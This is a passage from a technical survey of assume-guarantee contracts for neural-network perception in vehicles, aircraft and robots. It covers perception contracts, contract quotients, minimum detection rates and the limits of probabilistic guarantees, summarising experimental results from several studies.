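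To test the contracts beyond the training images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 further drives of 20 seconds each. For each estimate, they checked whether the contract correctly classified its effect on the invariant. It did so for 99.9 percent of estimates in the 30 easier regions and 88.6 percent in the ten harder ones. These figures measure how well the contracts separate harmless errors from harmful ones, not how often the network satisfied the contracts. In the ten harder regions, the network had already violated them on some of the training images.

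Results were similar for the second vehicle, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. From 7,733 simulated images, the loop found contracts in all 25 regions, and on 400 test drives the verdicts were right for at least 99.5 percent of estimates.

Li and colleagues applied perception contracts to aircraft, and they searched for the operating conditions as well as the map. In their first case, a simulated aeroplane descends from a point 2.3 km before the runway. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The requirement is that the aeroplane stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. The algorithm works as follows:

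1. It samples states and lighting conditions, and fits a map M whose sets are balls. A regression gives the centre of each ball, and a second regression makes the radius just large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
2. It calculates all positions the aeroplane could reach if perception returned any estimate in M.
3. If every reachable position meets the requirement, it returns the map and the lighting conditions.
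4. If some reachable positions do not, it splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the worst errors and fits a new map.
5. If all reachable positions at some moment lie outside the requirement, it returns the starting positions and conditions as a counterexample.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm returned a set of lighting conditions for which it had proved correctness. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings under these conditions, and all 30 met the requirement. Eight of ten landings under the lighting conditions that the algorithm had removed did not meet it. For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

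The second case was a drone that flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation with varying fog and light. The algorithm needed 23 rounds. All 20 flights under the conditions it kept met the requirement, and 19 of 20 flights under other conditions failed to meet it.

These results do not meet the definition of a perception contract. Conformance requires every estimate to lie inside M, but Li and colleagues found that only 92.4 percent of the aeroplane's sampled estimates and 72.4 percent of the drone's did. The proof therefore applies only to a system in which M replaces the network. Conformance was higher on the simulated flights, at 98.6 percent for the aeroplane and 93.6 percent for the drone. The claim that the real systems are safe rests on those flights, and 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.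 Probabilistic contracts address what a guarantee means when it is a rate.

Engineers can also write a perception contract by hand if the state is simple. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta did so for a car that must brake behind others on a three-lane highway, which is similar to the braking example. The perception contract allows an error of 2 m in the distance to each other car and requires the network to report the correct lane. The controller's contract requires braking when the estimated distance, minus 2 m, falls to the braking distance plus a 1 m threshold. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible runs for violations, proved in a few seconds that these contracts refine the no-crash requirement.

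Goyal and colleagues then monitored the contracts in a driving simulator, where an existing AI system called InterFuser drove the car. In 288 drives, the car crashed into a vehicle in front 62 times. InterFuser broke the perception contract in 169 drives, so it did not implement that contract. Most of these violations were harmless at the time. But in the seconds just before the 62 crashes, InterFuser broke the perception contract in 58 cases and the control contract in 52. Engineers can therefore use a contract to find which component to repair, even when the network does not satisfy it.

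### Stability, and correction while driving

Besides keeping a system within a safe region, a designer may want it to return to a target state after a disturbance. A cruise controller, for instance, should bring the car back to a gap of 50 m. Engineers prove this stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is small near the target and keeps falling until the system gets there, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. For the cruise controller, it could be the square of the difference between the gap and 50 m.

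Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, keep the conformance requirement but change the correctness requirement. The Lyapunov function must now decrease in every state outside the target region, whichever estimate in M(x) the perception returns. To check this, their program divides the states into a fine grid and computes an upper bound on the function's rate of change in each cell. If the bound is not negative everywhere outside the target, the program narrows the range of operating conditions, fits a new map and repeats the check.

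The tests used an automated landing system meant to stay within 3.6 m of a reference path. One set of images was simulated, and the other consisted of Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with artificial changes in brightness and up to 40 percent snow. For both sets, the method found a contract and a range of conditions under which the landing is stable. The Google Earth images are closer to real runways than the simulated ones, but their weather is still synthetic. As in the 2023 work, conformance is measured as the share of samples that satisfy the contract.

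Both kinds of contract help engineers before the system is in use. While the car is driving, its computer has only the estimate, not the true gap d, so it cannot look up M(d). *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the inverse of this map. The preimage M⁻¹(e) is the set of all true states in which the contract allows the estimate e. The method finds this set, picks the riskiest state in it, and has the controller act as if that state were the true one.

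Suppose the controller is designed for perfect perception and brakes at gaps of at most 40 m, and M allows errors of up to 2 m. An estimate of 42 m then means the true gap is between 40 and 44 m. The riskiest possibility is 40 m, so the car brakes. With a constant error bound, the correction is just a safety margin, like the 3 m margin that led to the 43 m threshold. It is more useful when errors vary between situations.

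Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system keeps its invariant if the network conforms to M and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking satisfies the second condition. It is less clear that steering does, because a command that keeps a car at the left edge in its lane can push a car at the right edge out of it.

The experiment simulated a car that follows another car and keeps its lane, in 54 scenarios combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With estimates from two networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies but crashed or left its lane in the 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 percent) safe. Journeys took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid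 failures by crawling or stopping.

Miao and colleagues trained a second network, on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, to return a spread of possible true states for each estimate, instead of calculating the preimage from a contract. On test data, the spread contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. They traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the spread did not contain it. Nine of the 12 happened with one of the three steering controllers and none with another, on the same roads and in the same weather. Different controllers take the car into different states and tolerate different errors, so a perception contract that works with one controller may not work with another.

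### Assumptions that no component can discharge

The network's accuracy satisfies the controller's assumption about estimates. The network also assumes clear weather, and nothing in the car ensures that, so the assumption stays in the system's contract. The manufacturer then has to tell whoever operates the car not to use the system in fog.

Even conditions that are easy to name can be hard to write down correctly. In the landing study, perception became unreliable when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15 on the simulator's scale. It also failed in nearly normal light when the sun stood at certain angles, because glare washed out the runway. But with the sun at the same angles and the ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, perception worked, because the sun made up for the missing light. Assuming "no low sun" would therefore exclude some good landings, and assuming "enough light" would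 admit some bad ones. A pilot would need the computed map of light and sun angles to check the true condition.

Assumptions about other road users are harder to rely on than assumptions about the sun. Goyal and colleagues assumed that no car would cut in so closely that braking could no longer help. In 146 of their 288 drives, another car violated at least one of the contracts that express this assumption. They kept the contracts unchanged because the monitor reports each violation. The monitor also showed that no car violated these contracts in the dangerous seconds before the crashes, so cut-ins do not excuse InterFuser's failures. They had generated the scenarios to surround the car with awkward traffic, so violations should be less frequent on an ordinary highway. Still, the guarantee was void in about half of the test drives, and engineers can learn little about those drives from it.

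The assumption that new images follow the same distribution as the training images differs from an assumption such as clear weather, which is true or false at each moment of a drive. A claim about a distribution is not true or false of any single drive, so the exact theory, which defines an assumption as a set of runs, cannot express it. Every conformance figure still depends on it. Li and colleagues write in the landing study that their results make sense only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples the contract is based on.

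One partial remedy is to add a component that detects violations of the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed run-time guards that work this way. A fog detector that hands control back to the driver, for example, would guarantee that the network is in charge only in clear weather, which would discharge the network's assumption. But if the detector is also a neural network with a camera, its contract raises the same difficulty.

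Research papers seldom state assumptions about perception. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time monitoring of systems that combine software with physical machinery. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labeled them by hand, often with several labels each. Of the assumption labels, 53.8 percent concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception together. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27 percent of the guarantee labels. Yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting performance or the existence of a workable control plan.

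Assumptions about neural networks were rare too. The few that papers stated usually described training or limited how quickly the output may change with the input, and neither kind establishes whether the output is correct. The survey recommends that papers state limits on sensor noise, delays and missing data, and the minimum rate at which the network must detect safety-critical objects, and then show how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. One paper it cites already does part of this, with a safety guarantee that holds as long as at most a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length.

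The survey has limits, which Li and colleagues discuss. They searched by keyword for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favoured work on modelling and verification over work on perception. The broad label for modelling assumptions may also include some about sensors or networks. Engineers may record assumptions in their own documents that they leave out of a paper because of page limits. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of what researchers write down than of what companies do.

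### What the numbers mean

The car can fail even when the manufacturer has stated every assumption and each component satisfies its contract, because the two contracts may use the same word for different things. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve meaning. An error in converting one representation to another can invalidate the reasoning that follows even if the data remain in a valid format. Their article is a research agenda, not an experiment, but the problem is easy to reproduce in the braking car.

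Suppose the camera sits 2 m behind the front bumper. The network's supplier measures the gap from the camera, and the controller's engineers measure it from the bumper. When the bumper is 40 m from the car ahead, the camera is 42 m from it, and the network may correctly return 44 m. The controller's braking threshold is 43 m, so the car does not brake. Both teams have fulfilled their contracts as they understand them. The composition formula does not reveal the mismatch, because both contracts call the variable d and the formula treats variables with the same name as the same quantity.

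Zheng and colleagues list what an interface should specify besides the format: units, coordinate systems, the time a value refers to, its uncertainty and its origin. The time matters because, if the car is closing at 20 m/s, an estimate from an image taken 0.2 seconds ago is 4 m out of date, which is more than the controller tolerates. They also ask for an explicit "unknown". If a network finds no car in the image and the software fills the empty field with a default of 100 m, the controller receives a valid value that was not measured.

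Goyal and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their simulations. Their formal model treated each vehicle as a point, while the simulator treated it as a box. A car straddling two lanes could have its centre in one lane and a corner in the other, so whether it counted as "ahead" depended on the description used. They rewrote the definitions in terms of the corners. Even so, in three of the 62 crashes, none of the automated car's contracts was broken. In each, another vehicle had hit the car from behind while changing lanes and dragged it along, and the simulation's crash check had counted this as a frontal collision.

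A careful contract could avoid the faults Zheng and colleagues describe in this example by defining d as the distance from the front bumper at the moment the controller reads the estimate. But engineers test the network's estimates against labels, which come from an instrument such as a laser scanner on the roof. In practice, the true gap for the network is whatever that instrument recorded, and someone has to check that it is also the distance in which the car must stop.

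## Computing the network's requirement from the system's

Nobody calculated the 2 m in the perception network's contract, and it is stricter than the controller needs. A designer who knows the contracts for the whole car and the controller should be able to work out what the network must still guarantee. Engineers call this the missing-component problem. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) traces it to work on communication protocols in 1983.

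### The quotient

Let C1 be the system's contract, C2 the contract of the part that already exists, and C = (A, G) the contract we are looking for, all saturated. The system works if C2 ∥ C ≤ C1. Putting the composition formula into the two inclusions for refinement gives

G2 ∩ G ⊆ G1 and A1 ⊆ (A2 ∩ A) ∪ ¬(G2 ∩ G).

The inclusion for guarantees requires G ⊆ G1 ∪ ¬G2. The inclusion for assumptions requires every run in A1 ∩ G2 ∩ G to lie in both A2 and A. Lying in A2 requires G ⊆ A2 ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ G2). By saturation, runs outside G already lie in A, so the condition for A becomes A1 ∩ G2 ⊆ A.

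We now have two limits on G, and G must respect both. Since ¬A1 ⊆ G1, their intersection simplifies to (G1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ G2). So C solves the problem exactly when its assumption contains A1 ∩ G2 and its guarantee lies inside that set. In other words, C has to refine the contract

C1/C2 = (A1 ∩ G2, (G1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ G2)),

which is called the quotient. Its defining property is that

C2 ∥ C ≤ C1 if and only if C ≤ C1/C2.

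The quotient is the least demanding contract that completes the system, and every stricter contract also completes it. Whole-number division has the same form, since 6 is the largest whole number x with 3x ≤ 20, and every smaller whole number also satisfies the inequality. In *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia note that nobody had a closed form for the quotient before their group's work. Damera and colleagues date that work to 2018.

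Under the formula, the missing part may assume that the system's assumption holds and that the existing part keeps its contract. It must then ensure the system's guarantee and everything the existing part assumes. Incer and colleagues express this with strong merging. Swapping the assumption and guarantee of C2 gives the contract from its neighbours' side, and merging that with C1 gives the quotient.

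### A tolerance for the braking network

The car's contract assumes clear weather and a gap of at most 100 m, and it guarantees full braking whenever the gap is at most 40 m. Dividing it by the controller's contract lets the network assume clear weather, a gap of at most 100 m and a controller that keeps its contract. The network must then ensure that the estimate is within 3 m of the true gap and that the car brakes fully at gaps of up to 40 m. The network doesn't control the brakes, but the controller's contract guarantees the braking once the estimate is within 3 m. The network therefore only has to keep its error to at most 3 m in clear weather at gaps of up to 100 m. The original 2 m contract refines this requirement, and so does a contract with a 2.5 m error bound.

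The quotient can also be a requirement that no network could meet. Suppose the controller's contract assumed a dry road as well, and the car's contract did not. The quotient would then require the network to keep the road dry. Nothing in the formula marks this requirement as impossible, so the designer has to notice this and move the dry road into the car's own assumption.

Removing the brake command from the network's requirement took a short argument, which a tool has to find by itself. Any refinement of the quotient also solves the problem, so Pacti returns one that uses only the missing part's inputs and outputs. (Its composition algorithm relaxes its result for the same purpose.) In an example from Rouquette and colleagues, a system must deliver o′ = 2i + 1 for |i| ≤ 1, and an existing part delivers o = 2i. For the missing part, Pacti returns a contract that assumes |o| ≤ 2 and guarantees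 o′ = o + 1, so the part's supplier doesn't need to know about i.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended this to contracts about behaviour over time, with an emergency brake as the example. The existing part is a vehicle whose speed, one second after a command, is within 0.5 m/s of the commanded speed u. The system's contract requires that speed to be low enough for the vehicle to stay at least 1 m short of an obstacle at distance d for the next second. For the missing supervisor, which issues the commands, Pacti computed the requirement u ≤ d − 1.5. The 1.5 m is the 1 m margin plus 0.5 m to cover the vehicle's tracking error.

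The quotient also required the supervisor to command at least 2 m/s repeatedly while the road is clear, because the system's contract called for progress. Without this requirement, a supervisor that never moves the car would pass. The quotient also included the vehicle's assumptions about commands, such as a limit of 6 m/s.

Computing this quotient and a composition of three contracts took less than a second in total. The results can be stricter than necessary, though. In random tests of the step that produces a quotient's guarantee, Narter and colleagues found no unsound results, but only 35.3 percent of the results on nontrivial problems were exact. The example also leaves out perception, because its supervisor reads the distance to the obstacle without error.

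### When the controller is the missing part

Dividing by the controller's contract turned the controller's assumption into the network's guarantee. If the network exists but the controller is missing, the same formula turns the network's assumptions into requirements on the controller. Damera and colleagues studied such a case in simulation.

A warehouse robot has to drive a 12 m route and stop at a dock within 90 seconds. It must not exceed 0.5 m/s and must stay at least 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses its path. Three components are fixed: perception, which locates people by matching camera detections to a laser scan; localization, which estimates the robot's own position; and the drive, which carries out commands. The missing part is the local controller, which decides how fast to move and turn.

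Perception guarantees reports that are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the distance to the worker by at most 0.30 m. This guarantee holds only if the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees per second) whenever a person is in view, because the camera image and the laser scan don't line up in faster turns. Localization and the drive also have turning limits, both 1.0 radians per second, but localization's applies only in the two seconds before a stop. The quotient contains all three limits because its guarantee includes A2, while a task description that covers only the mission contains none of them.

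The quotient also includes a clause on the true distance to the worker, which the controller cannot measure. Damera and colleagues replaced it with a stricter clause on the reported distance, much as the car's controller brakes at an estimate of 43 m to be safe at a true gap of 40 m. The reported distance must be at least 0.74 m plus the farthest the robot could have moved and the worker could have approached since the observation. At top speed, with a report 0.40 s old, this comes to about 1.6 m.

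They then gave the controller to a language model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, under three kinds of task description:

- **Derived requirement:** the strengthened quotient, as formulas with a sentence of explanation for each.
- **Mission only:** the mission, on the premise that every report from the other components is exact and current.
- **Plain language:** the mission and every fixed component's limits in words, with the safety margin left for the model to work out.

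The model could deliver a whole controller or a governor, a smaller program that corrects the commands of an existing route follower. If neither passed, it could choose from 384 ready-made governors. A test bench ran each candidate through 482 scenarios and returned the worst failures, for up to six rounds per kind of delivery. The bench simulated perfect neighbours for the mission-only description and neighbours at the limits of their contracts for the other two.

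The model did not write a controller or governor that passed the bench under any of the three descriptions, so all its accepted deliveries came from the menu. The study therefore shows little about how well language models write controllers, and more about how well the descriptions work as filters. Of the 384 governors, 12 passed the derived requirement and 112 passed the mission-only requirement. All 12 meet the system's requirement even with the neighbours at the limits of their contracts, but 88 of the 112 do not.

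More testing with perfect neighbours would not have helped. Damera and colleagues prove that such testing gives the same result for any two controllers that behave alike when every report is exact, no matter how differently they behave when a report is wrong.

With the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12 safe governors. With the mission alone, its first choice was safe, but 3 of 20 repeated choices were not. With the plain-language description, it also chose a safe one, so in this study a complete list of the neighbours' limits worked as well as the calculation. The calculation has an advantage when a neighbour changes. On an earlier version of the bench, with 288 of the governors, Damera and colleagues let perception's reports be 0.80 s old instead of 0.40 s. The number of governors that meet the system's requirement fell from 24 to 12, and the quotient accepted exactly those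 12. The mission-only requirement accepted the same 120 as before. However, the strengthened requirement, written in terms of what the controller can observe, had accepted 12 and now accepted none.

They also ran the chosen governors in the full simulator, with the robot's own perception software in place of the stand-ins. All of them, including one of the three unsafe choices, met the system's requirement in 30 ordinary episodes. If a robot violates its requirement with probability ε per episode, the probability of no violations in N independent episodes is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest ε still plausible at 95 percent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is 0.095 for 30 episodes. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand at the same confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

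To tell the governors apart, Damera and colleagues searched for a difficult setting in which every neighbour still met its contract. There the unsafe governor came within 0.14 m of the worker and broke the 0.40 m limit in 6 of 22 episodes. The governor chosen under the derived requirement never came closer than 1.4 m, but it ran only four episodes in this setting. A governor that fails in 6 of 22 episodes would complete four without a failure more than a quarter of the time, so the 1.4 m minimum distance is better evidence of safety than the absence of violations.

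The clearest test of a turning limit concerned localization rather than the camera. In every scenario, a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second just before the dock passed the mission-only bench but failed the derived requirement. In all nine episodes in the full simulator, it stopped about 0.26 m from the dock while its localization indicated that it had arrived.

Localization's limit on turning speed also shows that a quotient may require something no program can do. The limit applies during the two seconds before every stop, but a controller cannot know two seconds ahead that a worker will make it stop. The hand-written reference controller avoids this problem by never turning faster than 0.8 radians per second.

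Damera and colleagues also reversed the roles, with the reference controller fixed and the perception software missing. The quotient then required reports at most 0.40 s old with errors of at most 0.30 m. This time the language model did write the missing code, which matches camera detections to the laser scan, and the system met its requirement in all 30 episodes. This was the second attempt, after the first run in the full simulator exposed a lost laser scan, which the test bench had not included. The quotient is correct only as long as the components keep their contracts, so Damera and colleagues checked the fixed components' contracts in calibration episodes. As a result, they changed four bounds and repaired the perception software.

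### A test target from a model of the controller

The 3 m requirement for the braking network is the loosest one that follows from the controller's contract, but the controller needs less. Its rule is to brake fully when the estimate is at most 43 m. If we divide by that rule instead of the contract, the network's requirement in clear weather is only that the estimate be at most 43 m whenever the true gap is at most 40 m. Estimates that are far too low are acceptable, and so is any estimate at a gap of 60 m. But the designer has to recalculate the requirement whenever the rule changes, and a network that always returns 0 m would pass unless the car's contract guarantees progress.

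Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of calculation in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their method takes a state-machine model of the controller and the vehicle and computes the weakest assumption on the network's outputs, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the system safe. In the notation above, this assumption is the guarantee of the quotient when neither C1 nor C2 assumes anything and G2 is the model itself.

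The case study is an aircraft that steers along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and how far it has turned away from it. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided each quantity into three intervals, so that there are nine possible estimates. They first checked that the system is safe with perfect perception, which separates design errors in the controller from errors in the network. The method then works in four steps:

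1. It builds a model of the controller and aircraft in which the network may return any estimate at any time, and marks the unsafe states as errors.
2. It works backwards. If the aircraft can move from a state into an error before the network returns another estimate, the method marks that state as an error too, since the network cannot stop the aircraft from moving.
3. It groups states that the observable signals cannot tell apart, and marks a group as an error if any state in it is one.
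4. It permits all sequences that the system can never produce, and deletes the errors.

The remaining state machine is small and accepts exactly the safe sequences of true states and estimates. For each true state, the designer can read off which estimates would lead to an error. The result is a perception contract, computed without any images.

When an aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and heading at least 11.66 degrees further right, three of the nine estimates are allowed, and each makes the controller turn left. If the aircraft is equally far to the right but roughly parallel to the line, six are allowed.

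Testing against these sets is more forgiving than the usual test, which counts an estimate as correct only if it matches the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues published error rates for one of their networks, measured on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as they are in the published model, those rates imply that when the aircraft is far to the right and heading further right, the network returns the exact pair of intervals about 31 percent of the time and an allowed pair about 74 percent of the time. The other 26 percent lead straight to a violation in the model, usually because the aircraft leaves the taxiway and otherwise because it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line. So this network is far from meeting its requirement in that state, although an aircraft that steers well should rarely be in it.

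If a network did pass in every state, the whole system would be safe, provided the model of the controller and aircraft is right. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest using the sets as a training target, but they have not tried it.

They also propose running the requirement as a monitor during operation. The true state is not available then, so they computed a second version that refers only to the estimates. This monitor can still detect danger because the model fixes the starting position and moves the aircraft in exactly one way for each command. The sequence of estimates therefore determines the commands, which determine where the aircraft is. On a real taxiway, wind or a worn tyre would also affect the aircraft's position, so the estimates would no longer determine it. The monitor also interrupts the system eventually, because the calculated probability that a network violates the requirement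 approaches 1 as the drive gets longer. It does so more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

The method works with finer divisions. With 101 position intervals, the model had 92,709 states and the requirement had 301. The calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### Minimum detection rates

A requirement on every estimate is one that a real network will eventually break, so a designer may want to know how often it has to be met. Incer and colleagues answered that question with the quotient, by treating rates as ordinary variables. Their car approaches a crosswalk that has a pedestrian on it, some other object, or nothing, and it should stop only for a pedestrian. At each time step, a detector reports one of the three classes and the car follows the controller for that class. The calculation runs as follows:

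1. They describe the detector by its confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, the probability of each reported class. The detection rate t of a class is the probability that the detector reports it correctly.
2. From this table and the controllers, they build a Markov chain, a model in which the car moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program computes the probability p that the car behaves as required when a given class is on the crosswalk.
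3. They fix t, vary how the remaining errors split between the wrong classes, and compute p each time. Repeating this for several values of t gives a set of points, and linear programming finds a straight line below them. For pedestrians, the line gives p ≥ 1.58t − 0.622 for t ≥ 0.6. The condition on t becomes the controller contract's assumption, and the bound on p becomes its guarantee.
4. They combine the three controller contracts by merging.
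5. They write the system's contract, which requires a minimum p for each class as a function of the distance d to the crosswalk, for d between 1 and 10.
6. Pacti divides the system's contract by the merged controller contract.

| True class | Required p | Controllers' bound on p | Sampled range of t | Resulting minimum t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.99(1 − 0.1d) | 1.58t − 0.622 | from 0.6 | 1.02 − 0.063d, and at least 0.6 |
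| Other object | 0.8(1 − 0.1d) | 0.068t + 0.93 | from 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | 0.95(1 − 0.1d) | 0.2t + 0.799 | from 0.6 | 0.6 |

For pedestrians at d = 1, the system needs p ≥ 0.891, and 1.58t − 0.622 reaches 0.891 at t = 0.957. At d = 5, a detection rate of about 0.71 is enough. The required p falls to zero at d = 10.

The exact theory applies unchanged because rates are treated as variables. Pacti needs no concept of probability, since t and p are numbers like a voltage or a distance, and the controller contracts are linear inequalities between them. The team that trains the detector gets a few class-specific thresholds that it can check on a labelled test set. In an overall accuracy figure, good detection of empty crosswalks could mask poor detection of pedestrians.

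Two of the three thresholds, 0.3 and 0.6, are the lowest detection rates that Incer and colleagues sampled, not limits set by safety. The bound for other objects gives p ≥ 0.93 at any detection rate, which is more than the system ever requires, and for an empty crosswalk the system's requirement would allow a rate below 0.3. A worse detector might be just as safe, but the contract excludes it because nobody has calculated how the controllers would behave with it. The lines are also based on sampled points, not on a proof for every possible split of the errors.

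The Markov chain also makes a stronger, implicit assumption that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. It draws a new detection from the same table at each time step. At a detection rate of 0.957, the detector would then miss a pedestrian three times in a row in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches. But camera errors tend to persist, because the dark coat or low sun that caused the first miss is still there a moment later. If every miss lasted for the whole approach, the car would fail to see one pedestrian in 23, even though the confusion matrix would be the same.

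The value of t also depends on the test distribution. A detector that reaches 0.957 on daytime images may reach 0.8 at dusk. The contract does not specify which images to test on, so the engineer can enter either number.

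## Adding probability to contracts

According to the crosswalk calculation, the detector must recognise at least 95.7 percent of pedestrians at the shortest distance. Pacti treated that figure as an ordinary number, so the calculation doesn't define what it means for a network to implement such a contract. In the exact theory, components and guarantees are both sets of runs, and neither contains a rate.

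### Why "right 98 percent of the time" is not a set of runs

A supplier might want to guarantee that the braking network's estimates are within 3 m of the true gap in 98 percent of drives. An exact guarantee would need a set G of runs such that a network meets this requirement if and only if all its runs lie in G. No such set exists. Any run with an estimate off by more than 3 m could be among the rare failures of some network that meets the requirement, so G must contain every such run. But then a network that errs on every drive would also satisfy the guarantee.

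The argument works for any rate below 100 percent, because a frequency belongs to a whole collection of runs.

One reading of the phrase does fit the exact theory. "On every drive, at least 98 percent of the estimates are within 3 m" is true or false of each drive, so the set of drives for which it is true is a valid G. But this is a claim about every drive, and a single drive behind an oddly shaped trailer can make it false. It also allows long failures. An hour's drive at 20 images per second has 72,000 images, and the 2 percent of estimates that may be wrong could all fall in one 72-second stretch.

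### Sets of components

The general solution is to judge the component as a whole. A hyperproperty is a set H of components, and a component M satisfies it if M is a member of H. For an ordinary property G, M only has to be a subset of G. The standard example, which Incer and colleagues use in their work on hypercontracts, comes from computer security. A device has a secret input and a public input, and its output must not depend on the secret when an unprivileged user is operating it. If the secret, the public input and the output are all 1 in a single run, nobody can tell which input the device copied. Two runs with the same public input and different outputs are needed to reveal a leak.

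Robustness to small changes in the input is a hyperproperty for the same reason. *High Assurance Design of Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* writes a robustness contract for a neural network that requires close inputs to have close outputs. A violation is a pair of inputs, such as two images at most 0.3 apart with different outputs. The contracts for the ACAS Xu networks fixed the correct label for each ball of inputs in advance, so they only had to make claims about single inputs.

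Incer and colleagues allow such properties by replacing both the assumption and the guarantee with sets of components. A hypercontract is a pair (ℰ, 𝒮), where ℰ is the set of allowed environments and 𝒮 is the set of acceptable complete systems. M implements the hypercontract if joining M to any environment in ℰ gives a system in 𝒮. An ordinary contract (A, G) is the special case in which ℰ consists of all subsets of A and 𝒮 consists of all subsets of G. Refinement is still defined in terms of environments and implementations, and hypercontracts have their own versions of composition, the quotient and merging.

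The drawback is that a set of sets is hard to write down. If the device has four one-bit signals, there are 16 possible runs at any one moment and 65,536 sets of runs. There are then 2 to the power 65,536 sets of components, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Most of these sets have no short description, so a computer can't calculate with hypercontracts in general.

Incer and colleagues therefore single out downward-closed properties. If a component satisfies such a property, so does any component with a subset of its runs. A list of the largest components that satisfy the property describes it completely. The security property is downward-closed because removing runs cannot create a leak. With a one-bit public input and a one-bit output, its list has four entries, one for each function from input to output. With an eight-bit public input, the list has 2^256 entries.

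Calculating with these properties makes their lists longer. Composing two properties with k and k′ entries gives at most k × k′ entries, but their quotient can have k to the power k′. If each list has ten entries, the composition has at most 100 and the quotient can have ten billion. Composing two whole hypercontracts also requires quotients to find the allowed environments.

Robustness is downward-closed, meaning that it still holds when we remove some of a network's runs. A success rate is not, because removing the correct runs from a network that is right in 98 percent of its runs leaves one that is always wrong. The class of hypercontracts with a finite description therefore excludes success rates, the property that perception needs most.

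Sets of runs also don't record how often each run occurs. Two networks can have the same possible runs even if one fails on one drive in a hundred and the other on every second drive. To express a rate, a theory has to attach probabilities to the component or its surroundings. Hypercontracts leave open what a component is, so components could in principle have probabilities, but the cases Incer and colleagues work out use sets of runs or sequences of events without probabilities.

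### The probability of an implication

There are two obvious ways to attach a probability to a contract of the form "if A, then G". One is to use the probability that "A implies G" is true, and the other is to use the conditional probability of G given A. Suppose A is clear weather and G is good estimates from the network. If the weather is clear in 10 percent of runs and the estimates fail in half of those, "A implies G" is false in only 5 percent of runs, so its probability is 0.95. The conditional probability of G given A is 0.5. A buyer who sees the first figure would think the network fairly good, but its estimates fail half the time in the only weather the contract covers.

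The two figures are linked by

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G | A)).

The probability that the assumption fails or the guarantee holds is never lower than the probability that the guarantee holds given the assumption. If the second probability stays fixed, the gap widens as the assumption becomes rarer. For example, if the weather is clear in only 1 percent of runs, and a network that assumes clear weather meets its guarantee in half of those runs, the first probability is 0.995 and the second is 0.5.

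Saturation, which replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, is harmless in the exact theory because the same components implement the contract before and after. With probabilities, the saturated guarantee has the probability that A implies G. This equals the conditional probability of G given A only if the assumption always holds or the network never fails under it. Otherwise it is higher, because every run that violates the assumption counts as a success. A supplier can then raise the probability by adding conditions to the assumption, without changing the network.

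A manufacturer needs the probability of the implication to estimate how many accidents to expect, because one minus that probability is the share of all runs in which the network breaks its contract. But this depends on where people drive. If clear weather becomes eight times as common, the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.6, although the network is the same.

Conditional probabilities can mislead too, when the condition is something the network influences. Suppose the network detects the car ahead in 90 percent of images, and its estimate of the gap is within 3 m in 98 percent of those images. The 98 percent is a correct conditional probability, but the controller gets an estimate that accurate in only 88 percent of all images. The condition should be a fact about the world, such as the weather or the true gap.

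### Random inputs

A trained network usually gives the same estimate every time it sees the same image, so its failure rate describes how often it will meet images it misreads. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that engineers assign probabilities to hardware failures but not to software errors, which they try to remove. Perception errors have features of both. The network misreads the same images every time, like a program with a bug, but engineers can only report how often such images turn up.

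Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, put the randomness in the same place, outside the component. Their contract has three parts:

- an ordinary contract (A, G);
- a list of inputs that behave randomly;
- a probability distribution over the complete histories of those inputs.

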